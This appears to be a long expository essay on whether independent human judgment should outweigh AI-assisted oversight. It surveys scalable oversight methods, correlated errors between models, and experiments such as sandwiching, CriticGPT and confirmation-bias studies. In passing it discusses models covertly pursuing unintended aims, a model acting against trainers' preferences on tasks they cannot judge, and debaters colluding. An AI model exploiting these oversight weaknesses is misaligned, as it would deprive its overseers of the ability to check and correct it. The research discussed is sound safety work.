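# Should independent human judgment be valued above stronger AI-assisted oversight?

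## The dispute and the meanings of independence

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people judge whether an AI system's outputs and actions are acceptable. When the output is short and familiar, a competent person can check it directly. When it is long or technical, the person may need help, and the best help available is often another AI system. AI safety researchers disagree about how much of that help people should accept and whether they should keep some of their judgment independent of it.

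Suppose an AI system has written a four-thousand-line change to the software that moves money between a bank's accounts, and an engineer must approve the change or send it back. She has to work out what the change is for, understand the surrounding code, look at the tests that came with the change, and make sure it doesn't open a security hole. The discussion under *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, breaks down the review of AI-written code in much this way. The engineer can review the change alone, with a text editor and a debugger, or she can run a second AI model over the code as a critic and look at the lines it flags. The alignment researcher Jan Leike uses nearly the same case in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He argues that people are poor at finding every bug in a large code base, but that once a model has pointed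 to a line and named the input that breaks it, checking the claim is much easier than finding the bug would have been.

In this example, the engineer is the overseer, the system that wrote the code is the overseen system, and the critic is an assistant. If she reaches her verdict without output from any AI assistant, she has made an unassisted check, even if she used ordinary tools such as the debugger. If she reaches it after seeing what the critic wrote, she has made an assisted judgment.

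Some people think unassisted human judgment should take priority even when it is weaker than AI-assisted review. They value a person's verdict because it comes from outside the system under review, and they argue that an engineer who reads an AI critic's report first can no longer give such a verdict. They want her to make at least some judgments without seeing AI output, and they accept that she will miss some bugs the critic could have shown her.

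The opposing view holds that the purpose of oversight is to catch flaws, so overseers should use whatever arrangement catches the most without raising too many false alarms. Its supporters still want a person to decide, but they see no merit in her deciding with less information than she could have had. They value independence only insofar as it helps her catch more flaws.

The engineer doesn't have time to do both for every change, so the bank has to choose how she spends her hours. But part of the disagreement comes from the word "independent", which people use to mean at least three different things.

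### Scalable oversight

The side of the dispute that favours AI-assisted oversight has a research programme behind it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) named the programme "scalable oversight" and illustrated the problem with an office-cleaning robot. The owner wants an office that would still please her after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody can spend hours inspecting after every training episode, so the designers train the robot on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot that sweeps the mess under the rug does well on those signals. In this original form of the problem, a human could judge the work correctly given time, but could not do so often enough. Most of the paper's remedies were ways to use a few careful human judgments to guide a large amount of training.

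Later work addressed the harder case, in which more time would not be enough. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) formally states the standard assumption that people's true preferences are encoded by a function that is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI. Scalable oversight now usually means using AI to help people supervise AI on tasks they could not judge well alone. Google DeepMind calls this amplified oversight. Usage has not settled, however. The *Scalable Oversight* entry on LessWrong, last edited in December 2025, defines it as an approach in which AIs supervise each other, with humans less directly involved.

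Three methods recur in this literature. In critique, a model writes criticisms of an output and a person decides which are valid, as paid labellers did in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). *AI safety via debate* (2018) proposes debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a person picks the winner. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes recursive reward modelling, in which developers train a model on tasks that people can judge alone, use it to help people judge a more capable model, and repeat.

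In all of these, a person gives the verdict after seeing AI output. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that with each round the person does a smaller share of the evaluating and relies more on her assistants. They leave open whether mistakes in one round lead to larger mistakes in the next.

### Three kinds of independence

Independence of process means that the judge formed the judgment without input from the overseen system or the assistant, apart from the output under review. One can check this by finding out what she saw and when. A judge can lose much of this independence without noticing. When the labellers in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* had access to model-written criticisms, most of the criticisms they submitted drew on the model's, and they made further edits to only 15.3% of those.

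Independence of error concerns where checks fail. Two checks have it if, given that a flaw exists, one check's missing it makes the other no more likely to miss it. Let the engineer miss 20% of flaws when she reads alone, and let the critic miss 30% when it runs alone. If their errors are independent, the share that gets past both is

0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06,

or 6%. If the critic also misses every flaw that the engineer misses, the share is 20%, and the critic has added nothing to her reading. Out of a thousand flaws, 60 get through in one case and 200 in the other, although each check on its own is exactly as good as before. Writing *m*₁ and *m*₂ for the two miss rates, the general formula is

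P(both miss) = *m*₁*m*₂ + Cov,

where Cov is the covariance of the two checks' misses. It is zero when the errors are independent and positive when the checks tend to fail on the same flaws. It can also be negative, if each check happens to be strong where the other is weak, and then even fewer flaws escape.

The misses of two checkers can have a positive covariance even if the checkers have no contact. Suppose that half of the flaws are easy and half are hard. The engineer misses none of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, while the critic misses 10% and 50%. Their overall miss rates are still 20% and 30%. Suppose also that their misses are independent among flaws of equal difficulty. Then 20% of the hard flaws and none of the easy ones get past both, which makes 10% of all flaws, rather than the 6% expected if their misses were independent overall. Eckhardt and Lee derived the general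 result for separately developed computer programs, and Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies it to AI systems that write, defend and test software. Ghanem also claims that a common origin increases the overlap, because a model tends to pass the flaws that a related model tends to write. He calls the full version of that claim, across all three roles, a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured.

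Ghanem also gives a measure of the overlap, which is the ratio of the checker's miss rate on the overseen system's own flaws to its miss rate on flaws planted from another source. A ratio of one indicates independence, and a ratio of two would mean that the checker is twice as likely to miss the system's flaws as the planted ones. Under this measure, independence depends on both the checker and the system it checks, so the same checker may be independent of one code-writing system and closely tied to another.

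Independence of interest means that the judge, or whoever supplies the judge's tools, gains nothing from a particular verdict. The bank's engineer lacks it if her bonus depends on the release date. She also lacks it, less obviously, if the company that sold the bank its code-writing model also supplies the critic. Engineers have long cared about this kind of independence. Under IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying software, the people who check a system should be technically, managerially and financially independent of its developer. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers cannot credibly evaluate their own products, for the same reason that companies cannot audit their own accounts. The argument is sound within its scope, though most of the paper's authors work for Forum AI, a firm that produces independent evaluations, and so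 have an interest in its acceptance.

These properties don't always occur together, though people often speak as if they did. Knight and Leveson tested whether independent work produces independent errors by comparing 27 programs that different people had written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Ghanem attributes this to people with similar training making similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Likewise, two engineers at the bank who never confer have independence of process but may lack independence of error, because both may overlook a rounding error that their courses never covered.

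People can also make largely independent errors without following an independent process. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a study of an assistant for reviewing debt cases in which a court may rule for the creditor because the debtor never answered. Participants who used the assistant relied on it somewhat too much but still caught most of its mistakes, so the errors they made were largely not the assistant's. Independence of interest is separate from independence of both process and error. An outside auditor on a fixed fee may gain nothing from any verdict but still use the same model as the developer, with the same blind spots. The developer's own engineer may read the code without help and still have a strong interest in its approval.

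Independence does not make a check good. A coin toss is independent in all three senses, but it misses half of all flaws and wrongly flags half of all sound code. The coin is no more likely to miss the flaws the engineer misses than any others, so adding it to her reading would cut the misses from 20% to 10%. How good a check is depends on its catch rate, the share of real flaws it detects, and its false alarm rate, the share of sound outputs it wrongly flags. Independence affects only how much a second check adds to the first. Accuracy can also be mistaken for a lack of independence, because two accurate judges agree most of the time merely by being right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly, and measured how often the wrong answers matched.

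Authority to decide is separate from independent judgment. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer is formally in charge but has no practical capacity to judge independently. An engineer who approves forty changes a day on the critic's recommendation is in that position. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes a less obvious form, in which a person keeps the final decision but the system shapes her judgment by redirecting her attention and confidence. Someone can also be independent without having authority, such as an outside security researcher who reads the code alone and finds the hole but has no power to stop the release. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats authority as a separate design condition, which requires that a reviewer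 can override the system without harming her career.

### Hard cases

An engineer who checks an interest formula with a calculator uses a machine's output, but nobody would call this AI assistance. She keeps all three kinds of independence because the answer follows from a fixed rule, it does not indicate whether the code is acceptable, and any faults in the calculator are unrelated to the mistakes the overseen system tends to make. Much the same is true of some tools that do bear on the verdict, such as programs that detect memory errors by fixed rules. Ghanem prefers these to a second language model wherever they exist, since a memory checker does not share a language model's tendencies. But their coverage is limited, and a memory checker cannot help with a rule that lets the wrong person withdraw money.

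An overseer who uses a search engine still reads the sources and draws the conclusion herself. Her process stays mostly independent, though the search ranking affects what she reads first, and if an AI-written answer heads the results page, she is using an assistant whether she meant to or not. Her errors may become a little more like those of the system she oversees if both have learned from the same popular, outdated web page. Using the search engine doesn't affect her independence of interest unless the system's developer also runs it. Some evidence suggests that source material interferes less with a person's judgment than conclusions do. In the fact-checking experiments of *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw an AI assistant's search results, the evidence it had gathered, or a debate did no worse than unaided raters on the items where the assistant was wrong. Raters who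 saw its verdict together with its reasoning or its confidence did do worse on those items. This is called over-reliance, where a person follows a mistaken assistant and does worse than she would have done unaided.

An AI summary of the record looks safer than it is because it expresses no verdict. Leike and colleagues list summarising among the ordinary forms of assistance, and in one of their examples the person who judges an AI-written novel works from a plot summary instead of reading the book. A reviewer who works this way loses process independence. She keeps some error independence, because she can weigh any problem the summary mentions and disagree with it. But she will miss any problem it omits unless she returns to the record, so on omissions her errors are identical to the assistant's. If the overseen system summarised its own work, or its developer supplied the summariser, she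 also loses independence of interest.

Buying the critic from another developer is the usual remedy for conflicts of interest, and it mostly works. The seller has no stake in approving a rival's code, although it may have one in finding fault with it. Buying from another developer does not improve independence of process, and it reduces shared errors less than buyers might expect. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes grew more similar as capability rose, which suggests that the strongest critics are the most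 likely to share the overseen system's blind spots. Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 it cites for human forecasters.

A panel of critics may not solve this problem for a bank. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3% on legal questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. These results concern exam questions and forecasts, several of them with models that developers have since replaced, and they may not carry over to code review. The nearest evidence on code is somewhat more encouraging. Ghanem cites a preprint by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who had AI agents write many versions of one program. Taking the majority answer of three versions cut the average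 number of failures from about 387 to 131. Using a model from a different developer therefore provides some independence of error, but the bank can find out how much only by measuring the pair in question.

The engineer could write down her verdict before she sees the critic's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends this order, and Ghanem makes it a condition of effective review. The first verdict is an unassisted check, reached by her own process, and any later revision is an assisted judgment. The bank has both only if it keeps the first verdict on file and acts when the two differ. If the second overwrites the first, writing the first may still make her more careful, but the bank has no independent check. Even the first verdict may become less independent over the months, because an engineer who has read several hundred reports from the same critic has probably begun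 to check the same things it does. Recording her verdict first also does not change whatever interest she has in the outcome.

The last case is an unaided reader who sees only the records that an AI selected for her. She reads no AI-written text and hears no AI opinion, and she would sincerely report that she had judged alone. But the AI's selection is itself assistance, so by the strict definition hers is not an unassisted check. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, observes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, as well as on the reviewers' competence, though its experiment did not test any reviewers. Suppose, as before, that the AI overlooks 20% of flawed records and the reader misses 30% of the flaws in what she receives. If the two checked every record independently, 6% of flaws would escape. When the reader sees only what the AI selects,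 a flaw is caught only if the AI selects the record and she then notices the flaw. That happens 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the time, so 44% escape. Even a perfect reader would miss the 20% that never reached her. Checking a random sample of the records that the AI passed over would catch some of those.

Each kind of independence comes in degrees. An AI may give a judge nothing, a selection of records, a body of evidence, a set of criticisms or a finished verdict. The overlap of errors can be estimated as a number, and a stake in the outcome may be anything from a salary to a vague wish to get along with colleagues. Even people who check work without AI help may share some of a model's errors, because language models learn from what people wrote and may have learned their mistakes. Spiro compared the average errors of his models with those of human forecasters in five subject areas, using questions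 that had closed before the release of ChatGPT, and found a correlation of 0.87. Five areas are too few to establish much. If the correlation reflects a real similarity that extends to code, an engineer who has never read AI output will still overlook some of the same bugs as the model, because both learned from the same programmers.

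## The argument that overseers need AI help

The case for AI-assisted oversight rests on four premises:

1. AI systems take on harder and harder work, while people's unaided ability to judge that work stays about the same.
2. Judging a criticism is easier than finding the flaw.
3. Even an imperfect assistant therefore raises the overseer's catch rate.
4. The person still decides, so the oversight remains human.

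If all of them hold, a bank that keeps the critic's report from its engineer lets more bugs through without gaining any human control.

### How the argument works

In his February 2023 talk, Leike drew the opening premise as a graph. As AI improves, it can do harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate stays roughly level. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to earn high ratings, should start failing near the point where AI passes that level. The graph is a sketch that isn't based on data, but the trend is hard to dispute, since a better code-writing model doesn't make the engineer read faster. The graph doesn't show how much of the work is too hard for her to evaluate reliably. If most changes to the bank's software stay short and familiar, she needs help with only a few of them.

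The claim about criticisms is a special case of what Leike considers a general principle, that evaluation is easier than generation. Computer scientists believe that some problems have solutions that are hard to find but quick to check. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can choose a smartphone they could never build. Leike grants some exceptions. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing one's name is easier than telling whether a scribble is one's signature. A deliberately hidden security hole is probably another exception.

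Even where the principle holds, it only helps the overseer check problems that the critic reports. When the critic reports no bugs, the engineer has nothing to confirm, so the share of bugs she catches still depends on what the critic finds and how much she reads herself.

Suppose, as before, that she catches 80% of flaws alone, that the critic catches 70%, and that their errors are independent. Suppose also that she recognises nine in ten of the critic's valid criticisms. If she reads as carefully as she did without it, her catch rate becomes

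0.80 + 0.20 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.926,

or about 93%. But she may begin to skim because the critic has already been over the code. If she then finds only 40% of the flaws herself, the rate is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.778, slightly worse than working alone. The break-even point is about 46%. On these numbers the critic can do a good deal of damage to her reading and still leave the bank better off. Still, how she will read with a critic beside her is a fact about behaviour, and only experiments can establish it. They have to count false alarms as well, because a critic that flags every line has a perfect catch rate.

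Leike would like machines to do all the cognitive labour of evaluation so that people can concentrate on expressing their preferences. He hopes to achieve this through recursive reward modelling, and he sorts tasks into levels by how much help people need to judge them. At level one, they need no help. The engineer and her critic are at level two, where she can confirm each reported bug herself. At higher levels, the assistant does work that she could not check directly. Leike worries that a model might recognise that a task is above the level its trainers can judge, and then act without regard to their preferences. The claim that the person still decides is most convincing at level two, which Leike thinks would take researchers very far on its own.

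### Experiments that supported it

Testing this requires tasks that people find hard but whose right answers are known. Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, in which the model knows more than the participants but less than a group of experts, who grade the results. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version at Anthropic, with an answer key in place of the experts. Their participants chatted with an unreliable dialogue model while answering multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from specialist exams, and the rest were about stories of about 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to read. They could ask the model anything and restart the conversation to see whether its answer changed.

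On the exam questions, participants scored 57% alone and 75% with the model, while the model scored 66% by itself with the best prompting. On the stories, the corresponding scores were 49%, 77% and 67%. Participants working with the model therefore did better than either did alone, even though neither could do the tasks well. They still scored below experts, whose scores earlier work had put at 90% on the exam questions and 94% on the stories.

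The groups were small, with five participants per task, and the conditions were favourable. Bowman and colleagues dropped the best participant from each task because that person had beaten the model without its help (with 84% and 89%), and the design required participants to lack something the model has. They acknowledge that this makes it harder to see cases where the model doesn't help. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which overseers rarely do. Even so, they were overconfident on the exam questions. When their pooled vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

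*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions from the same collection of stories, with judges who could not see the stories. Two copies of a model defended opposite answers for three rounds. Both could quote the story, and software marked the quotations that matched the text. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, about as often as people in earlier work who had read the stories. The judges were right 78% of the time with a single AI consultant that the researchers told to defend the wrong answer half the time, and 60% of the time with only the question and the two answers.

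Comparing against the 60% makes the help look more valuable than it would be at the bank, because those judges had nothing to read and were guessing, whereas the engineer has the code in front of her. The debates also relied on the marked quotations. Khan and colleagues expect that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to find out. Their experiment supports the view that people can weigh opposing claims well when they can trust the evidence. It also gives some reason to prefer two advisers to one, because when the researchers selected arguments for persuasiveness, AI judges became more accurate with debaters and less accurate with a lone consultant.

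Neither experiment involved anyone looking for flaws in a long piece of work. To test that, Leike had suggested in his talk that researchers plant a flaw in a real model answer and see whether evaluators find it with and without an assistant. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI paper that Leike co-authored, used planted flaws. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one as if they had caught it in review. The researchers trained CriticGPT, a model of the GPT-4 family, to criticize such code and compared it with human reviewers. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and typically spent about fifty minutes on each example.

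CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs. Raters who did not know which criticisms came from the model preferred its criticisms to the human ones more than 80% of the time. For errors that ChatGPT had made itself, the figure was 63%. The lower figure is probably the better guide for the bank, because most of CriticGPT's training examples contained planted bugs. Someone in Leike's audience had a related worry, that an assistant might learn to spot the tampering instead of the flaw. McAleese and colleagues tested this and found that small models struggled to tell altered code from the original, though larger ones did better.

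The human reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments. They also lacked knowledge of particular software libraries, and some of the bugs were hard to see. McAleese and colleagues are sure some people could outperform the models, but the reviewers in the study were the contractors OpenAI actually used.

Other contractors started from CriticGPT's draft and edited it. Their reviews were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, which supports the claim that an assistant helps people catch more bugs. They often deleted the model's comments and more rarely added their own. As a result, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself and reported fewer that did not exist. The extra catches therefore came from the model, and the contractors mostly reduced false alarms. The contractors also recognised some of the bad criticisms, which is fairly direct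 evidence that people can judge them.

### What later work changed

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) questioned whether participants in the 2022 experiment had been overseeing the model at all. They counted the messages in transcripts from Bowman and colleagues. On the exam questions, participants had sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. If cross-examining the model had produced the gains, one might expect participants to have sent more messages when they ended up right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the question themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they did not.

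An invented example shows how far that strategy can go. Let people know 40% of the answers for certain and guess among four options on the rest. Alone, they score 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 55%. Let the model be right on 75% of the questions people know and on 60% of the others, which gives it 66% overall. People who answer what they know and copy the model elsewhere then score

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 76%.

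The three results are close to the 57%, 66% and 75% that Bowman and colleagues measured, even though nobody in the example evaluates an argument. The advantage over the model comes entirely from familiar questions that the model gets wrong, so it disappears once a model knows everything its overseers know.

The message counts are only weak evidence that this happened. People probably ask more when a question is hard, so long conversations would be associated with wrong answers even if asking helped. The pattern was also absent from the story questions, where participants could hardly have known the answers beforehand. On those questions, they used the model to find passages, read the passages themselves, and still scored ten points higher than the model. The reanalysis therefore casts doubt on only one of the two gains.

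Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own on subjects in which outsiders would have little to contribute: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In Study 1, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions, first alone and then after a conversation with GPT-3.5. They knew the model was usually but not always right. The researchers had tested the model on the questions beforehand, and gave each person three it had got right and one it had got wrong. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, below the 75% they would have scored by adopting the model's original answers.

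That four-point loss is the net result of two larger effects. People ended up right on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, a catch rate of about 38%. The overall score implies that they ended up wrong on roughly 100 of the 576 it had got right, a false alarm rate of about 18%. Not all of the 72 show that people detected an error. In 40 cases they had drawn contradictions out of the model or pieced the answer together by probing it, but in 20 the model had supported the right answer during the conversation. On the questions the model had got wrong, the conversations on average still moved people towards the wrong answer, about half as far as they moved people towards the right answer on the questions it had got right.

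Half of the participants had also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. They scored 73%, against 69% for the rest, but the benefit was not significant in the planned test. In a further analysis, they did better than the others on the questions where the model was wrong.

In Study 2, people had more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each worked through 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question they recorded a first impression, read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, spent about twenty minutes researching online without AI, and gave a final verdict. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written for checking its answer. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. People with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%, a difference well within chance. Among the 67 people in the first of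 two waves, the list seemed to do slight harm. This effect disappeared in the second wave, whose members received revised instructions and a bonus for every right answer.

Another ten people did the same research without AI and scored 73%. The group was small, and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random. Two members scored higher than any of the 106, and two scored below 60%. Still, the result does not suggest that reading GPT-4's answer added anything to twenty minutes with a search engine.

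Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits existing beliefs. One participant who had accepted a wrong answer explained, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." This participant had treated not finding a contradiction as support for the answer. Experts who looked at the cases where GPT-4 had been wrong thought that only 39% of the research questions it suggested were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

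These results count heavily against questioning a model about its own work, or asking it how to check that work, but less against using a critic that reports specific bugs. In both studies the assistant was the overseen system itself or another copy of it. Participants received no specific criticism of the answer they were judging, except in Study 1's arguments for both sides, which did seem to help where the model was wrong. The participants were also laypeople, while the bank's engineer is a specialist. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of *Confirmation Bias*, treat Study 1 as preliminary and write that little can be concluded from their null results about the promise of scalable oversight in general. They add that the bias may be weaker among expert judges.

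Recchia and colleagues also identify a gap in the evidence for debate. Khan and colleagues compared debate with a consultant who was wrong half the time, so judges who always agreed with the consultant would have scored 50%. A real model chooses the answer it defends and is usually right, so debate would have to do much better to beat always agreeing with it. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method had done better than judges who only heard a frontier model argue for its own choice.

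### Why keep the person?

If people with AI help do worse than the AI alone, the argument for helping the engineer starts to look like an argument for replacing her. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence for this objection. It pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 and compared each human-AI combination with whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combinations did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better than people, but the combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI.

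That pattern is awkward for anyone who accepts the opening premise that AI's work is outgrowing people's ability to judge it. If the premise is right, AI will more and more often be the stronger partner, which is the kind of case in which human-AI combinations lost.

Defenders of assistance can point out that the comparison is demanding. They claim only that a person does better with help than without it, and the evidence for that is good. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and keep up to date with minimal human involvement. In its latest run, which covers 420 papers, human-AI combinations beat humans alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues' result also depends on older studies, since they found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. These findings are a reason to give the engineer a critic, but they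 don't explain why the bank needs the engineer.

A better reply is that accuracy on a test is a poor measure of an overseer. Somebody who copied the model's original answer to every question in Study 1 would have scored 75% and caught none of its errors. The participants scored 71% and caught 38% of the errors, but raised about 1.4 false alarms for each one they caught. They were therefore worth having if a missed flaw does more than 1.4 times as much harm as a false alarm. That condition is easy to meet in a bank's payment software, where a false alarm takes some of a programmer's time and a missed flaw may cost customers their money.

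This rebuts the proposal to trust the overseen system, but not the proposal to let the critic decide alone, which is the one the bank would consider. The best evidence for keeping the engineer alongside the critic is that contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did. Such editing is valuable, but only as long as people can lower the rate at which critics invent bugs.

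Defenders can also attribute the poor results to the way the experiments combined people with AI. An overseer doesn't have to rule on every case. When Khan and colleagues discarded the debate verdicts in which judges were less than 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of those. A bank could let its engineer settle the changes she is sure about and send the others to a colleague. The kind of help matters too. In the fact-checking experiments, giving people evidence misled them less than giving them a verdict. It is reasonable to hope that a better arrangement would help, but defenders still have to show that it beats deferring to a model that is nearly always right.

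Some people would keep the engineer whatever the scores, because they think a human decision matters for its own sake. Removing her also creates a practical problem. Researchers can tell that an AI did better alone only because they have the right answers to compare it with. The bank has no such answers for new code, so it cannot tell whether its critic is good enough to work unsupervised, and it cannot rely on the critic's own reports to find out. In the full sandwiching design, human experts settle this by grading the results. Nobody can grade the results of tasks that are too hard for the experts, and Leike calls knowing when to trust an assistant a core open part of the problem.

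## The argument that AI help ends independence

Critics raise three objections to AI-assisted oversight. A person may not know when to trust an assistant, the assistant may overlook the same flaws as the system it helps to check, and a person who works from the assistant's output may no longer contribute a judgment of her own. These objections call for different remedies, and an assistant that avoids one of these problems can still have the others.

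### Circularity

In the LessWrong post *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* (25 January 2023), David Krueger complained that this research mostly makes AI more capable. He later added that his main concern was a "chicken-and-egg" problem. Suppose the bank calls its code-writing model safe because an engineer approved the model's work with a critic's help. Her approval is good evidence only if the critic is trustworthy. If somebody vouched for the critic with the help of an earlier assistant, the same question arises about that assistant. Krueger compares this to a proof by induction with no base case, because nobody has shown that a first assistant is safe.

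Krueger would rather have developers build AI for simpler tasks that people feel competent to judge unaided or with conventional tools, though he sees some use for assisted judgment as a second filter alongside unaided judgment. A commenter replied that the danger lies in building such capable systems at all, and that once they exist, people will probably want aligned AIs doing complex work to help them survive. This reply gives a reason to doubt Krueger's remedy, but it doesn't supply the missing base case.

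The engineer can confirm the bugs that a critic reports, so she has to trust it only when it reports nothing. But judging a system safe mostly means concluding that there is nothing to report, so she has to trust the critic for most of that judgment.

One reply is to begin with assistants weak enough for people to check by hand and use each to help check the next, as in recursive reward modelling. This assumes that human checks find the weak assistant's faults, and that an assistant that behaves well on tasks people can judge will also behave well on tasks they can't. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* quotes OpenAI's plan for aligning much more capable systems, which listed that kind of generalisation among the things its researchers still wanted to understand and control. The risk of failure also grows with the number of steps. If every step has a 95% chance of producing a trustworthy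 successor, the chance that ten steps in a row succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

Google DeepMind has published something close to a base case, an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developer never intended, because it lacked the necessary stealth or awareness of its situation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six outside reviewers, after three months of part-time work, thought DeepMind had not established that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2012, for instance, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million, although nobody was hiding anything. An assistant too weak to deceive anyone could still overlook a change like that. The reviewers also describe how a company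 that relies too heavily on its current model could let its defences weaken, which a later model could exploit. The step from one assistant to the next could then fail even if the first was safe.

Debate avoids the problem more directly because it doesn't require an honest assistant. The designers reward each debater for winning, so each has a reason to expose the other's false claims. They assume instead that true claims are easier to defend than false ones, that the debaters don't collude, and that the judge wants the truth and can follow the argument. At least one debater must also know about a flaw to expose it. Two copies of one model, as in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, would both stay silent about a bug the model cannot recognise.

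OpenAI's plan also included training misaligned models on purpose and confirming that its methods detected the worst kinds of misalignment. If this works, developers can trust an assistant the way they trust a thermometer tested at known temperatures. They still have to assume that deliberately misaligned models resemble the ones that arise by accident. A month after Krueger's post, Leike said that nobody really knew how well the proposed methods of scalable oversight worked. The circularity objection is therefore best read as a demand for evidence. Developers can provide that evidence where answers are known, but they haven't provided it for work too hard for experts to grade.

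### Shared errors

Even a trustworthy assistant is of little use if it misses the same problems as the system it helps oversee. Critics argue that language models share many blind spots and that the overlap grows as the models improve. If so, an assistant helps least on difficult work, where the overseer most needs it.

Goel and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of this overlap that they call Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. To allow for the agreement that accuracy alone produces, it compares two models' actual agreement with the agreement expected of unrelated models of the same accuracy:

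CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two unrelated models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would both be right on 64% of the questions and pick the same wrong option on 0.20 × 0.20 × ⅓, or about 1.3%, so their expected agreement is about 65%. If two models with the same accuracy actually agree on 80%, their CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. CAPA is zero for unrelated models and one for identical, fully confident ones. Unlike an earlier measure, it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probabilities that models give to each option, so models that split 51–49 and 49–51 between two options count as similar even though their top answers differ.

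Goel and colleagues then had nine models, without an answer key, grade 39 models' answers to difficult exam questions. The judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family scored a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model from Meta as 67% correct, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions the Llama model had scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%. Part of the pattern arose because strong judges resemble strong models. But after controlling for the judged model's accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.60 to 0.65 for the smaller judges and 0.35 to 0.45 for the larger ones. Shared errors could explain this without favouritism, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is judging will mark the wrong answer correct.

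Goel and colleagues found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. They sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with similarly accurate models from other developers. Question difficulty explained little of the increase in similarity. But the data came from multiple-choice questions, and the researchers say they have shown correlation, not causation.

Choosing an assistant that makes different mistakes could help, but such an assistant is hard to find. Their own results support the idea, since models trained on another model's answers improved more when the two were less alike. In September 2026, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested the leading models of that summer as judges of which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, each chose correctly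 on 91% to 93% of pairs from a test called RewardBench, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Across all six leading models in the study, the average correlation was 0.42 for pairs of models from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models, so changing supplier made almost no difference.

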